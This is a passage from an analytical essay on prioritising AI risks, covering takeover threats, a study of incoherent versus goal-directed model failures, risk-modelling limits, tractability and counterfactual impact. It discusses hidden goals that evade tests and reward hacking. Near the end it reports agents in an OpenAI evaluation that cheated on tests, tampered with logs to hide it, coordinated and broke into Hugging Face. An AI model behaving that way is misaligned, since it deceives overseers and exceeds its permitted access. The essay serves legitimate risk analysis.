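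Someone can doubt that a danger is close and still want rules against it. In a 2026 note about Anthropic's own data on automation, Narayanan warns against confusing delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating whole processes, faster progress, recursive self-improvement (AI that improves itself repeatedly) and an intelligence explosion. If METR is right, faster progress has arrived at one company. Recursive self-improvement and an intelligence explosion are still forecasts. Narayanan expects people to remain a bottleneck, because they can't specify some essential work well enough to hand it over, but also describes a closed loop of self-improvement as "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than limits on computing power.

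In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. A commenter on the forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. Such commitments make a dispute easier to resolve because both sides know in advance what to look for.

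Even without such a resolution, the two sides have found policies they both support, and they did not first have to agree on the probability of a takeover. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor devoted a section of *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* to why a middle ground is hard to find. Two months later, they and the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. In it, Kapoor and colleagues recommend independent audits, openness from AI developers and a ban on AI systems controlling critical infrastructure by themselves. They also want to prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring.

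### Measuring how AI systems fail

A takeover by an AI system pursuing its own goals requires a system that pursues goals consistently. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, investigated whether current systems fail in that way or in a more random one. They split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another when it attempts the same task repeatedly. For numerical answers,

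average squared error = bias² + variance

In this invented example, the correct answer is 10:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error | Share due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0% |
| 11 or 15, equally often | 9 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

In the second row, the average answer is 13, 3 away from the correct one, and each answer is 2 away from the average. Squaring these distances gives 9 and 4. Hägele and colleagues call the last column "error-incoherence". The first model makes the same mistake every time, as a system pursuing the wrong goal might, while the third makes a different one each time.

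The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025, so these models are now old. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions such as whether the model would resist being changed. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related formula that compares the probabilities a model gives to the options with the correct answer. They scored the repairs by which automated tests the new code passed.

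The clearest finding was that variance made up a larger share of the models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, even though models reason for longer on harder problems and make more random mistakes on them. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same problem, the longer attempts were considerably more incoherent, though about as accurate overall.

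Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

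The researchers infer from these results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. In a blog post, Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They conclude that research on reward hacking and goal misspecification has become relatively more important. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted, and goal misspecification means training the system towards the wrong objective.

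### From test errors to research priorities

That conclusion requires several steps beyond the measurements, and critics have questioned most of them.

The measure describes the kind of error a model makes, not how often it fails or how capable it is. In the table above, the third model has by far the smallest error and the highest incoherence. A superhuman system that almost always achieved its goals, with tiny random errors, could also score close to 100% incoherence. Variance doesn't always mean confusion, either. A system that varied its strategy on purpose, as a good poker player does, would look less coherent than one with a fixed, losing strategy.

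Bias is ambiguous too. A small model that keeps giving the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably doesn't know any chemistry, and isn't pursuing a goal of its own. A model with a hidden goal might answer every test question correctly and act on the goal only when it had a real opportunity, so its test errors would not reveal the goal. The researchers agree that hidden goals and open-ended behaviour are hard to measure with their method, which requires a known right answer.

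A defender of the study could reply that a few measurements are better than none, and that trends in the performance of small models have often continued in much larger ones. The results are slight evidence against one worrying possibility, that AI systems become generally competent before they learn the right objective. Such systems would tend to fail skilfully and in the same way each time, and the models in the study mostly didn't, at least on long tasks. This is a reason to lower the probability of A somewhat, but the experiments don't show by how much.

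Even if most serious failures are random, most catastrophes might not be. A random error can do great damage, but a series of random errors is unlikely to keep defeating the people trying to stop the damage. A system that consistently pursues a goal can try again when people block its first attempt. As an invented example, suppose 990 of 1,000 serious failures are random and 10 are consistent. If one in 1,000 random failures and one in five consistent failures lead to catastrophe, the random failures will cause about one catastrophe and the consistent ones two. Consistent failures would then make up 1% of serious failures but about two-thirds of catastrophes.

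The ranking also depends on severity. If the study leads the moderate analyst to move two percentage points from A to the remainder, the expected loss falls from 5 to 3 for A and rises from 1.5 to 1.7 for the remainder, so A's is still larger. With B fixed at 20%, the ranking would change only if the analyst lowered A's probability below about 1.8%, a cut of nearly two-thirds.

The final step is to decide how much effort an expected loss justifies, which depends on how much of that loss the work can prevent. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini to the same science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging ten answers removed about nine-tenths of it. Averaging had no effect on bias. Variance is therefore the easier part of the error to reduce on an exam, but it can be very hard to reduce when an AI agent takes actions it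 can't undo, such as deleting a database.

The recommendation to work on reward hacking rests more on theory than on the experiments. The researchers believe that their tasks involved no meaningful misspecification, because the objectives were correct answers and working code. But they expect that as AI becomes more capable, its variance will shrink and it will get better at learning what its training rewards. If the training rewarded the wrong thing, that mistake would then account for most of the remaining error, and the error would be consistent. The most capable systems would fail by competently pursuing a bad objective, not by getting distracted like the AI in the power plant.

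A catastrophe of that kind would still be a case of A, since badly designed rewards can lead a system to pursue a goal of its own. The recommendation is mostly about which causes of A to study, so it gives little support for moving effort from A to the remainder.

### What risk models cannot yet do

Better estimates would settle some of these disputes, and researchers are trying to build models that provide them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, governance and risk analysis. A typical risk model starts with a danger, such as AI that can find software flaws, and traces the steps by which it could cause harm. Analysts then estimate the probability of each step and the size of the damage.

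They conclude that existing methods of risk assessment can't yet support comparisons between different kinds of AI risk or measure how well safety measures work. Weighing A against the remainder requires comparing different kinds of risk. Cybersecurity has records of past attacks and a shared catalogue of attackers' methods, but loss of control over AI has no such catalogue and no historical equivalent. A team that ranked threats by adding up whatever its models covered might put cyberattacks first partly because they are easier to model.

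Leaving out scenarios makes the estimate of a threat's total probability too low, so many current estimates may be lower bounds. A lower bound may be enough to show that a threat deserves attention, but not that it is smaller than another threat, because the missing scenarios could reverse the order.

Most models also assume that the steps are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack has three steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the attack has a 12.5% chance of success when the steps are independent, but a 50% chance when they always succeed or fail together. Modelling these connections soon becomes unmanageable, since five factors form ten pairs and ten factors form 45. Workshop participants doubted that more complex models were worth building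 with so little data, because complexity can make poorly founded estimates look precise.

The hardest problem is checking whether a risk model is right, since there are no past AI catastrophes to test it against. Researchers can still test parts of a model. In an uplift study, for example, novice hackers attempt a task with and without help from AI. The results can correct an estimate for one step of an attack, but not for the whole attack.

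### Choosing without agreed numbers

A decision may not require precise probabilities. An analyst can replace each estimate with a range and check whether the ranking changes. If A has a probability between 3% and 15% and the remainder between 10% and 20%, A's expected loss is between 3 and 15 and the remainder's is between 1 and 2. A ranks first across these ranges, even though its probability is uncertain by a factor of five and may be lower than the remainder's. If the range for A starts at 0.5%, its expected loss could be as low as 0.5, so the ranking is no longer clear. Severity and the effect of the work also need ranges.

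Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different figures for the yearly damage and still agree about which safety measure would help most. That agreement can matter more than the figures to someone choosing a measure. Disagreement between models also helps show which assumptions the answer depends on. But agreement gives little support for a measure if the models share a mistaken assumption.

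Where the ranking does change, an analyst can look for an option that does reasonably well under every estimate. The next table shows how much each option reduces expected loss under the sceptical, moderate and worried analysts' estimates. As before, a year of work on A or the remainder removes a tenth of that threat. A broad measure removes 6% of both.

| If this analyst is right | Work on A | Work on the remainder | Broad measure |
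|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.035 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Worried | 3 | 0.1 | 1.86 |

The broad measure is never the best choice, but it achieves at least 60% of the best result whichever analyst is right. Work on A achieves a fifth of the best result if the sceptic is right, and work on the remainder achieves about a thirtieth if the worried analyst is right. Someone who doesn't know which analyst to believe therefore has a good reason to choose the broad measure.

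The drawback is that this method treats falling short as equally serious whichever analyst is right, although far more is at stake if the worried analyst is. If all three analysts are equally likely to be right, work on A removes 1.17 units on average and the broad measure only 0.76. Even if the sceptic has a 90% chance of being right and the worried analyst 10%, work on A still removes more on average, 0.31 units compared with 0.22. People who are willing to assign such chances, even roughly, should probably use the average. Those who think the chances would be meaningless will prefer the broad measure, as Narayanan and Kapoor presumably would if it fitted their idea of resilience.

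A third option is to spend some of the effort finding out who is right. This research is valuable only if its result could change the decision. In the earlier example, the assumptions behind A have a 10% chance of being true, and A has a 50% probability if they are true and 0% if they are false. A has a severity of 100, and a year of work on it removes 5 units of expected loss if the assumptions are true and none if they are false, or 0.5 on average. A year of work on the remainder removes 0.15 in either case.

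Without research, a team should choose A. If a study could reveal whether the assumptions were true, the team would work on A if they were and switch to the remainder otherwise. The average benefit of each later year would then rise to 0.635 (10% of 5 plus 90% of 0.15).

However, research takes time away from prevention. A team with ten equally productive years would remove 5 units by working only on A. If it spent the first year on a conclusive study, it could expect to remove about 5.7 units in the other nine. If the study took three years, it could expect to remove only about 4.4, so it would do better to start on A immediately. The break-even point is a little over two years. A study that left some doubt would have to be even shorter to be worth the delay.

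## How much an extra unit of effort achieves

A large threat is a poor target if nobody can do much about it. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health in some way, according to 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Yet very few institutions study how to prevent its physical causes, partly because many scientists think the problem is very hard. (80,000 Hours is an organization that gives career advice.)

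So far in the running example, a year of work has usually removed the same share of either threat, so A is the better target because its expected loss is larger. Suppose instead, again with invented figures, that one unit of effort, such as a year's work by one team, removes 10% of the remainder but only 2% of A.

| | Expected loss | Share that one unit removes | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
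| Remainder | 1.5 | 10% | 0.15 |
| A | 5 | 2% | 0.10 |

The remainder is now the better target, but not just because it is more probable. If a unit of effort removed 4% of A, it would remove 0.20, and A would be the better target again with every probability unchanged. The two targets are equally good if a unit of effort removes 3% of A.

### Three ratios

The share that one unit removes depends partly on how hard the threat is to reduce and partly on how many people are already working on it. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework separates the two. In 80,000 Hours' version, each factor is a ratio:

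- Importance = good done / % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra unit of resources

When an analyst multiplies the three, "% of the problem solved" cancels out, and so does "% increase in resources". What remains is

good done / extra unit of resources

which is the quantity that someone with one more unit to spend wants to know. Because the middle terms always cancel, the formula is true by definition and assumes nothing about the world. It is useful if the three ratios are easier to estimate separately than their product.

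Suppose 5 units of effort already go to the remainder and 25 go to A, and that increasing the effort on either by 1% removes 0.5% of the threat.

| | Loss removed by solving 1% | Share solved by 1% more effort | Increase from one extra unit | Loss removed by one extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 0.015 | 0.5% | 20% | 0.15 |
| A | 0.05 | 0.5% | 4% | 0.10 |

These are the same totals as before, but A and the remainder are now equally tractable in the framework's sense. An extra unit of effort removes a larger share of the remainder only because fewer people work on it. Calling A "intractable" because one more team would make little difference, and then marking it down again for being crowded, counts the crowding twice.

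The framework also requires a decision about where one problem ends and another begins. 80,000 Hours points out that a carefully chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Fighting malaria looks better than "global health" because malaria is a particularly promising part of it. In the example, a unit spread over the whole of B in the existing proportions, one-sixth to the remainder and five-sixths to A, would remove about 0.11. That is less than the 0.15 it would remove if it all went to the remainder. Spreading effort over a broad problem achieves an average of what it would achieve on each part, so it can never beat spending everything on the best part. The monotonicity rule always favours the broader scenario and this comparison always favours a narrower one, so neither is a fair way to choose between them. (A single measure that reduces every part at once is a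 different matter.)

### Diminishing returns

Each extra unit of effort usually achieves less than the one before, because people take the best opportunities first. Immunizing children is extremely effective, but governments and large foundations already pay for so much of it that a new donor may struggle to find a good opportunity to fund more.

A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort achieves about the same amount. Cotton-Barratt gives two arguments for this assumption in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014) and related essays.

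One concerns a single problem whose difficulty is a mystery, such as building an economical fusion reactor. If people can't tell whether the solution will take ten units of work or ten thousand, Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly over each doubling. If the solution will take at least x units and at most y, then

chance of success by the time people have spent z units = log(z/x) / log(y/x)

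A range of 1 to 1,000 units of effort contains about ten doublings, each with a 10% chance of success. Doubling from 1 to 2 takes one extra unit, while doubling from 500 to 1,000 takes 500.

The other argument is about fields with many problems. A field might have ten problems that take 1 unit of effort each, ten that take 10 and ten that take 100. If hard problems are no more valuable than easy ones and people start with the easiest, each batch brings the same benefit for ten times the effort of the one before. Cotton-Barratt finds a similar pattern if people choose problems by their ratio of benefit to effort. The pattern is less exact if they work on all the problems at once. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units reduced the value of the next unit by a factor of 1.4 rather than 2.

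Research on medicines provides some evidence of diminishing returns. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Stricter regulation and other changes may explain part of the fall, which stopped around 2010. Durvasula, Eyuboglu and Ritzwoller (2024) describe a broader pattern that economists use to argue that medical research is becoming less productive. Spending and publications seem to keep growing, while health improves at a steady pace. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern if spending grew by a constant percentage each year, since every doubling would take equally long and achieve the same amount. The pattern would also arise if useful research had constant returns but made up a shrinking share of all research.

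Diminishing returns limit how long a threat should stay the priority. In the example, work on the remainder starts by removing 0.15 per unit, so the remainder should get the next unit of effort. If returns are logarithmic, this rate falls to 0.10 once total effort on the remainder has risen from 5 units to 7.5, and A is then an equally good target. After that, the best division of new effort is 10 units to A for every 3 to the remainder, in proportion to their expected losses. Most of the new effort would then go to A, even though the remainder would still be more probable, at about 12% compared with 5% for A.

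Some problems don't have diminishing returns. Clearing a large heap of rubbish costs about the same per tonne however much other people have already removed. The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives too much weight to neglectedness, and for work like this that criticism is clearly right. Returns can also increase at first. Early in 2020, doubling the money for a COVID-19 vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing directly, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have achieved a lot.

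### How much tractability varies

80,000 Hours scores problems on scales that cover eight orders of magnitude for importance, six for neglectedness and four for tractability. Tractability arguably varies less, by a factor of about 100 among the problems people seriously consider.

The argument's baseline is a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double their effort. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, for the same 10% chance. With that much effort, people could probably have a better than 10% chance of solving most solvable problems. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would certainly be solved by one doubling. Such problems are rare, because somebody has usually solved them already. That leaves a range from a 1% to a 100% chance of success per doubling.

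If this is right, tractability can still easily reverse a ranking. A's expected loss is just over three times the remainder's, which is far less than a possible hundredfold difference in tractability. But tractability could not raise a threat above another that was 10,000 times larger and equally neglected.

The argument assumes roughly logarithmic returns and a problem that somebody knows how to start on. Nobody researches teleportation, because it may be physically impossible and there is no plan for achieving it. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that such problems were not important, whatever the reward for solving them, because "we do not have an attack". Much of the dispute about working on A is over whether anyone has an attack on it. Some researchers think they can make AI systems safer by testing and correcting them. Others think these methods will stop working on systems much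 more capable than people, and that nobody has a replacement.

### Where success is nearly certain or nearly hopeless

For a threat that people either avert or don't, a curve of the chance of success against effort is often S-shaped. It is almost flat where success is nearly hopeless, steep in the middle and almost flat again where success is nearly certain. In the usual mathematical version, the logistic curve, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If each unit raises them by a tenth, the gains are:

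| Chance of success now | Gain from one more unit (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 99% | 0.1 |

On this curve, an extra unit of work achieves no more for someone who thinks an AI takeover is 99% likely than for someone who thinks it is 1% likely. A threat can therefore become less worth working on as it becomes more probable.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2023 that AI risk lies between a hopeless problem and one that will be solved without extra effort. Karnofsky gave humanity more than a 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if research on the problem stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. It might be easy to make roughly human-level AI systems do what people intend. Such systems could then outnumber dangerous ones and help with safety research, monitoring and computer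 security. Modest precautions, such as training some AI systems to look for signs of danger in others, could improve the odds. Karnofsky also thought that humanity could lose even if these efforts went well, so "every little bit" of work would help.

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic and places humanity near the bottom of the curve. People who share this view tend to conclude that ordinary improvements hardly matter and that effort should go to buying time and finding exceptionally original researchers. They expect either that AI will become much more powerful than its supervisors too quickly for safe human-level systems to help, or that even human-level systems will have dangerous ambitions. Karnofsky thought each was possible but less than 50% likely. Karnofsky was optimistic partly because leading models in 2023 had received little training that rewarded them for results on long tasks,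 a situation Karnofsky saw as relatively safe. This reason has since weakened, because developers now use far more of that training.

Karnofsky's uncertainty doesn't by itself show that AI risk is on the steep part of the curve. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or hard, with a 1% chance. The overall chance of success is 50%, but the next unit of effort adds only about 0.1 percentage points in either case. The uncertainty supports working on A only if it includes cases where the outcome is close enough for effort to change it. Karnofsky's examples of imperfect precautions that might or might not be enough support working on A better than the 50% figure would.

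A large effort can still be worthwhile when the chance of success starts near the bottom. In the table's model, raising it from 1% to 50% takes about 48 units. The first unit adds only a tenth of a percentage point, but the average over the whole effort is about one percentage point per unit. A funder who can pay for all of it should compare that average with what the money could achieve elsewhere, while a donor who can pay for only part of it has to consider whether others will fund the rest.

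People can also misjudge where they are on the curve by treating a guess about difficulty as a fact. Suppose others will put 100 units into a problem. Someone who is sure it needs 110 will conclude that ten more units guarantee success, while someone who is sure it needs 200 will conclude that ten more achieve nothing. But if the requirement could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000 units, with each doubling equally likely, ten more units raise the chance of success from 50% to 52%, which is less than the first person expects and more than the second does.

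### "Worst things first"

American regulators argued at length in the 1990s about ranking risks by size. Graham and Richardson (1995), in *Ranking Risk Inequities*, describe a "worst-first" strategy in which officials rank risks from most to least serious and spend more on those near the top. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published such comparisons in 1987 and 1990. They suggested that the public worried most about problems like hazardous waste sites, while scientists worried more about global warming and damage to the ozone layer. William Reilly, a former head of the agency, later told Congress with satisfaction that the share of its resources going to "high-risk" problems had risen from roughly 15% to 30%.

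That figure measures spending on large problems, not how much those problems shrank. At a November 1992 conference, whose papers appear in *Worst Things First?*, critics asked whether ranking problems was just an intellectual exercise when the country needed solutions. Graham and Richardson, who were sympathetic to risk ranking, also suggest that ranking solutions may be more useful in the long run. For example, persuading people to stop smoking reduces both cancer and heart disease, which are separate items on a list of causes of death.

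The best-known evidence that solutions differ enormously comes from *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995). Tammy Tengs, John Graham and colleagues collected estimates for 587 measures in the United States and calculated what each cost per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, and others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved.

| Kind of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
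|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

At these medians, the money that saves one year of life by controlling toxic substances would save about 147 years through medicine. In a follow-up study of 185 measures, Tengs and Graham estimated that the country could save 60,200 more lives a year by moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures.

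In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling disputes that estimate. Of the 185 measures, 90 were environmental, and the EPA had never put 79 of those into effect. Tengs said that the study had treated only 20 of the 185 as completely unimplemented, so it must have treated at least 59 of those 79 as if somebody were paying for them. If nobody was spending that money, it couldn't be moved to a better use. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of the measures voluntarily, but Heinzerling doubts that they would do so at such high cost. The study also left out benefits other than lives saved, which matter a lot for environmental rules.

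These objections badly weaken the 60,200 figure. They weaken less the finding that some ways of saving lives cost far more than others, though omitting benefits probably exaggerates the gap between medicine and toxin control. None of the nine most expensive toxin controls in the first study ever took effect, often because officials thought such measures weren't worth the cost. The agency may therefore have been ranking solutions better than its critics assumed.

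Effectiveness also varies widely within a single field, where benefits are easier to compare. 80,000 Hours describes a 2006 comparison of 107 health programmes in poor countries. The average programme prevented the loss of 23 years of healthy life per $1,000, but the median prevented only 5, because a few excellent programmes raised the average. Someone who chose an ordinary programme for a major disease could easily do less good than someone who chose one of the best programmes for a disease that does less harm.

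Pannell and Gibson (2014), in *Testing metrics to prioritise environmental projects*, measured the cost of ignoring such differences. They used data on 129 real projects, mostly Australian, to simulate lists of 100 proposals. They then ranked the proposals by expected benefit per dollar and compared the results with those of cruder methods. With enough money for about a tenth of the proposals, the losses were:

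| How the funder chooses | Benefits lost |
|---|---|
| Ignores the value of what is at stake | 20% |
| Ignores cost | 26% |
| Ignores effectiveness, risk of failure and cost | 37% |
| Considers everything, with typical errors of 30% in each estimate of benefits | 10% |
| Picks at random | 81% |

Ignoring the size of the stakes also caused a large loss, so the results don't support looking only at solutions. Ignoring only effectiveness caused a loss of just 6%, because these projects didn't differ much in effectiveness. The loss would be larger if work on one AI threat were many times as effective as work on another.

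### When fixing is the bottleneck

Extra effort of the wrong kind can achieve little, even against a tractable threat. AI models have become very good at finding flaws in software, but somebody still has to repair those flaws. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the AI company Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. It counted 217 marked "fixed" and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Just over 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some repairs may be missing from the ledger, and maintainers may have had little time to address the newest reports, but the gap is very large.

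Suppose AI finds 100 flaws a month in a program and its maintainers can fix 10. Doubling the number of maintainers would repair another 10 a month, while doubling the search would only add 100 more to the list. More searching could still help if it uncovered a few especially dangerous flaws that the maintainers could fix first, and AI that writes reliable repairs could remove the bottleneck. An analyst who gave "software flaws" a single tractability score would miss these differences. A similar bottleneck could arise with A if tests revealed dangerous behaviour in AI systems much faster than researchers learned to correct it.

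### Guesses that suit the guesser

All these calculations assume a figure for how tractable an AI threat is, and nobody knows the true figure. 80,000 Hours calls tractability the hardest of the three factors to score, because it requires predicting what future work will achieve. The survey by Saeri and colleagues didn't measure it. Someone who already wants to work on A can assume that a unit of effort removes 4% of it, while someone who prefers the remainder can assume 2%, and each will find that the framework supports their preference.

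Ranking threats by probability or expected loss alone still involves a guess about tractability, because it assumes that a unit of effort removes the same share of each threat, which is unlikely.

A bad guess may also do less harm than it seems. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of research on nuclear fusion with the formula

benefit per dollar = p × B / (R × log(y/z))

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. With a benefit of $1,000 billion, spending of $5 billion and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times as large, each dollar brings about $22. If the work turns out to need 10,000 times the spending so far rather than 100 times, the logarithm only doubles, and each dollar still brings about $11.

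The logarithm does not protect against mistakes about p in this way. If the chance that fusion will ever work is 1% instead of 50%, a dollar returns about 43 cents. Pessimists and optimists about A disagree mostly about this kind of probability, the chance that anyone can make very capable AI safe before somebody builds it.

In Pannell and Gibson's simulation, using rough estimates lost only 10% of the benefits, while ignoring three factors lost 37%. That is somewhat reassuring, but the simulated errors were random, so a project was as likely to look too good as too bad. Guesses that suit a conclusion all err in the same direction, and for AI threats they could be wrong by a factor of ten rather than by 30%.

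An analyst can make such guesses harder to skew by writing them down before calculating the ranking, and by naming the project that would remove the claimed 2% or 4%. The analyst can also work backwards from the break-even point. In the example, this means judging only whether a unit of effort on A removes more or less than 3%, though even that will often be too hard. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident in a ranking only when one problem scores about 100 times as high as another, and treats differences of up to about thirtyfold as close calls. By that standard, the remainder's lead over A, 0.15 to 0.10, is a close call, since it is only a factor of 1.5.

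## What would happen without the extra effort

Some of the expected loss that extra effort removes might have disappeared anyway. If a charity pays to fix a software flaw a week before the manufacturer would have fixed it, the charity has added only one week of safety. In the running example, one more unit of effort removes 0.15 units of expected loss from the remainder and 0.10 from A, so the remainder looks like the better target before accounting for what would have happened without that effort.

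An effort's counterfactual impact (the difference it makes to what happens) can be smaller than it looks, because other people might have done the same work anyway, or because another threat might still kill the people the work saves.

### Work that others would have done

Suppose other people would have achieved two-thirds of the reduction in the remainder anyway, and none of the reduction in A. (These shares are invented too.)

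| | Expected loss removed by one unit | Part that would have gone anyway | Counterfactual impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

A is now twice as good a target as the remainder, although no probability has changed. A becomes the better target once others would have achieved more than a third of the reduction in the remainder. With the remainder at 0.05, the remainder becomes the better target again if others would also have achieved more than half of the reduction in A.

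"Anyway" often means "later". Suppose the danger from the remainder falls evenly over three years, and others would do the same work a year from now. A team that does it today prevents only the first year's share of the loss, which is again 0.05. If others would take two years, the team prevents 0.10, as much as it would by working on A. (Diminishing returns are a different matter, because they depend on work that people have already done.)

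More probable threats will plausibly get more attention from others without the extra effort. They tend to be visible, and their victims complain, sue and take their business elsewhere, which gives companies and legislators reasons to respond. If that is right, a threat's greater probability can count against putting extra effort into it.

Ordinary self-interest is sometimes enough to stop an attack. Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, told a US Senate hearing about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). An AI system directed the attacker towards the network that runs the utility's equipment and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials, which it presumably would have done even if nobody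 had ever funded AI safety research.

### Probable harms that nobody repairs

Many small and midsize American utilities are less well prepared. Gaudette said that they lack the staff, funding and visibility to monitor their networks effectively. An attack on a water supply is a familiar possibility, but its probability has not been enough to attract the necessary funding.

One reason for such neglect is that the people who could prevent a harm often don't have to pay for the damage. Suppose an AI company can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would prevent $50 million of damage, of which only $2 million would fall on the company. The safeguard would save society $40 million on net, but the company would lose $8 million by adopting it. Liability law can narrow this gap. Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it." The law professor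 Paul Ohm urged Congress to consider strict liability for AI agents that cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was not careless.

Liability works only if someone is left to sue and the company can afford to pay. A company worth $500 billion would go bankrupt whether it caused $1 trillion or $100 trillion of damage. Liability therefore gives companies more reason to prevent ordinary accidents than the worst cases of A, which supports the argument for leaving ordinary accidents to them.

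Harms can also go unrepaired because each victim loses too little to act. A fraud that takes $20 from each of ten million people costs them $200 million in total, but few people would hire a lawyer to recover $20. Other harms stay hidden. Senator Andy Kim worried at the hearing that policymakers don't know how many incidents involve AI agents, because companies may never report many of them.

Congress has a poor record even on familiar dangers. A bipartisan bill on children's online safety has repeatedly stalled, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). Congress has also done little about a bipartisan Senate group's 2024 recommendation to spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. Whether others will deal with a threat seems to depend less on its probability than on whether someone who would suffer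 the losses is able to prevent it.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's president, Chris Painter, told the Senate hearing that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 eventually took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the tests, he said, and spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with logs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable model that the company used only for internal research, and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

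Agents that pursue aims nobody gave them and hide what they are doing resemble an early stage of A more than anything in the remainder. Incidents far short of a catastrophe can therefore make A visible too, so it may not stay neglected even if it is improbable.

Some officials responded explicitly to the break-in. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced that the state had demanded answers by subpoena. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that wanted the company to account for the incident. Hawley opened an investigation in September, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging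 Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the incident.

Other measures came after the break-in without clearly resulting from it. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that California's governor had signed two laws on AI audits by 10 September. Legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, long before any agent entered Hugging Face. LaCasse also relays a report that senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill. People familiar with the talks said the main motive was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had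 warned that the race to build self-improving AI could lead to human extinction. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) likewise links the new urgency in Congress to warnings from industry leaders. The break-in may have drawn more attention to Coxon, but the reports don't establish that.

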